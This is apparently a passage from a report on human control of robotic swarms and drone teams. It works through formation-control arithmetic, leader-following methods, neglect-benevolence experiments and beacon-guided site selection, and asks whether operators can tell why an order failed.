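Here vᵢ is the robot's velocity, xᵢ its position and xⱼ a neighbour's position. The offset dᵢⱼ is robot i's desired position relative to that neighbour, and k sets how strongly the robots hold formation. The operator's command is uᵢ, which is zero for any robot the operator is not steering.

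Suppose four drones hover in a square with k = 0.1 per second, and the operator steers one away at 1.0 m/s while the other three hold their positions. For every metre the drone is out of place, each neighbour adds 0.1 m/s in the opposite direction.

| Distance out of place | Pull from three neighbours | Operator's command | Drone's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.3 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
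| 2 m | 0.6 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 3 m | 0.9 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 3.3 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The drone stops 3.3 m out even though the operator is still commanding full speed, and it drifts back when the operator lets go. Doubling the command only moves the stopping point to 6.7 m. On a map showing a hundred metres of ground, the drone would hardly seem to have responded.

If the other three drones are free to move, they follow, so an operator who wants to send one drone somewhere slowly moves the whole formation instead. The steered drone gets 2.5 m ahead of its place in the formation, and all four then travel at 0.25 m/s, a quarter of the speed the operator commanded. With 40 robots linked in the same way, the group would move at 0.025 m/s.

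An operator who steers one robot has more influence over the swarm if the other robots recognise that robot as a leader. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) compares two methods. An explicit leader's command spreads through the swarm with a label that marks it as the leader's. A tacit leader looks like any other robot, so its neighbours average its heading with everyone else's. In Sycara's illustration, the explicit method took 20 rounds of communication and the tacit method took 4,000. At one round every two seconds, that would be 40 seconds versus more than two hours. The tacit method tolerates errors better, but an operator using it could easily conclude that the swarm was not receiving commands.

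Researchers have also given operators force feedback from groups of robots, including up to six simulated drones. In one swarm system, a powered joystick applied the average of the forces pushing the robots away from obstacles, and operators found more targets with it. But opposite forces cancel in an average, so if a wall pushes one drone to the left and a tree pushes another equally hard to the right, the operator feels nothing. The operator also can't tell from a strong force which drone is in difficulty.

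### Waiting for a swarm to settle

Swarms can respond badly to commands that come too quickly. In a simulation described in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), the operator sent one heading to all 40 robots, but each robot had a different random error in its sense of direction. To correct for these errors, each robot changed its heading every two seconds to the average of its own and its neighbours' headings.

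Suppose three robots in a row receive a command to drive east, and each can sense only the robot next to it. The table shows the angle between each robot's heading and east, with positive angles to the left.

| Time | First robot | Middle robot | Last robot | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60° | 0° | −30° | 90° |
| 2 s | 30° | 10° | −15° | 45° |
| 4 s | 20° | 8.3° | −2.5° | 22.5° |
| 6 s | 14.2° | 8.6° | 2.9° | 11.3° |

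The robots end up agreeing on a heading about 9° left of east. A new heading command brings the errors back. If the new errors are as large as the first, an operator who repeats the command every two seconds keeps the spread at 45° or more, and robots that keep driving in such different directions may lose sight of each other. Walker and colleagues use the term neglect benevolence for the benefit of leaving the swarm alone while it settles.

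An impatient operator is likely to repeat the command, because the robots at first fan out as if they had ignored it. Repeating it would make sense if the robots had ignored the command or the message had been lost, but here it makes the swarm start over.

Twenty-one people used the simulated swarm to search a field for 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm found few targets. Each person searched three times: without delay, with a 10 s delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

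| Average | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity measures how firmly the network of neighbouring robots holds together, and is zero once the swarm has split. With a delay, operators gave fewer commands and the swarm was significantly better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as support for neglect benevolence. The result supports it only for cohesion, because operators found the most targets without a delay, when they gave the most commands. With the predictive display, they gave about a third fewer commands and did not find significantly fewer targets. Waiting may therefore lose operators few targets, but the experiment does not show that it helps them find more.

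The theoretical case for neglect benevolence is stronger. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that it exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for the best time to issue a command. The effect occurs because a swarm moving toward one formation may pass close to the next one on the way, so diverting it then takes less time than diverting it at once. In one of Sycara's examples, the best time to command a change of formation was 20.6 s, and 10.0 s was too early. In another, the swarm split when the command came immediately and only four robots reached the goal, whereas all the robots reached it when the command came later.

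Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that participants learned to approximate the best time to give a command, and that displays of how close the robots were to agreement could help. Participants could have learned to wait without knowing why an early command fails.

### Persuading a swarm to choose

A swarm can also resist an operator's decision about where to go. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, simulated 100 robots that chose a site the way honeybees choose a nest. Robots explored, returned to a hub to recruit others, and settled on a site only when all the robots at the hub were signalling for it. The operator could not choose the site but could place beacons to attract robots.

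Thirty-six people each did three trials of about 16 minutes. One group could place eight beacons at once, and another could place only one. A third group also had one beacon, but software set a limit, between one and five, on how many robots could answer calls in a given direction until they had returned. The on-screen information was correct in one trial, left out the best site in another, and gave wrong site qualities in the third.

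| Trials in which the swarm chose the best site | Eight beacons | One beacon | One beacon with limited response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct information | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Best site missing | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Wrong site qualities | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| No site chosen in time | 7 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 6 of 36 |

Overall, the swarm chose correctly 60% of the time with an operator and 34% without one. The amount of influence the operator had made no significant difference by itself, but its effect depended significantly on the operator's information. Operators with wrong information may have needed several beacons to check it, while those with correct information could do harm by continuing to intervene. Some placed beacons so persistently that the robots never reached agreement. In other trials, the swarm was split between two similar sites and the operator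 had too little influence to break the tie.

The limit on responses had improved results when Ashcraft and colleagues tested it with simulated operators, but with human operators it had the lowest success rate of the three. It also made the swarm's behaviour harder to interpret. If only three robots answer a beacon, the software may have stopped the rest, or they may be busy assessing other sites. Each robot also had a 20% chance of ignoring a beacon, and the screen did not show where robots were once they left the hub.

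Ashcraft and colleagues observed that users seemed to spend most of the time "convincing the swarm to converge". They suggest that letting the person make the final choice would have saved much of that time with little effect on the result. The operator would then have priority over the decision, while the robots could still explore freely.

In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), operators controlled a helper robot that herded a swarm they could not command directly. Built-in herding manoeuvres improved performance and reduced workload compared with driving the helper by hand. The operator has only one robot to command, but the swarm may still not go where the helper pushes it.

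### Whether operators could tell why an order failed

None of these experiments tested whether operators could explain why a vehicle or swarm had not carried out an order. Researchers measured targets found, ground covered, workload, confidence and the number of commands. Clare and colleagues came closest by testing awareness and collecting comments. However, their test questions were about the mission, not the planner's reasons, and the comments came from a few people who chose to mention the problem.

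A direct test would be fairly simple with a planner like the one in OPS-USERS. When a task popped out of the triangle, the experimenter could ask the operator whether the cause was time, fuel or priority, then check the answer against the constraint that blocked the task. A swarm is harder to test because there may be no single cause. The drone that stopped 3.3 m out of place was responding to three neighbours at once, and in a larger swarm those neighbours would also be reacting to others.

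Telling operators that something is wrong helps. In an experiment Sycara describes, a panel listing every robot that reported a failure worked better than a queue that sent operators to one robot at a time. Those alerts were about faults, however, and an operator alerted to a refused order would also need to know whether to repeat it, change it or wait.

The people in these experiments may also differ from those who will supervise such teams at work. Only one of Clare and colleagues' 30 participants had served in the military, although the simulated mission included approving weapon launches. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on using swarms in emergencies, argues that meaningful human control depends on what operators can see and whether they can contest and override the system. It also raises the question of what such safeguards assume about an operator's ability to recognise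 when the system's priorities have become inadequate. The operator whose drone keeps turning back may be authorised to change the planner's objective but spend the mission repeating the same order because they don't recognise that the objective needs changing.
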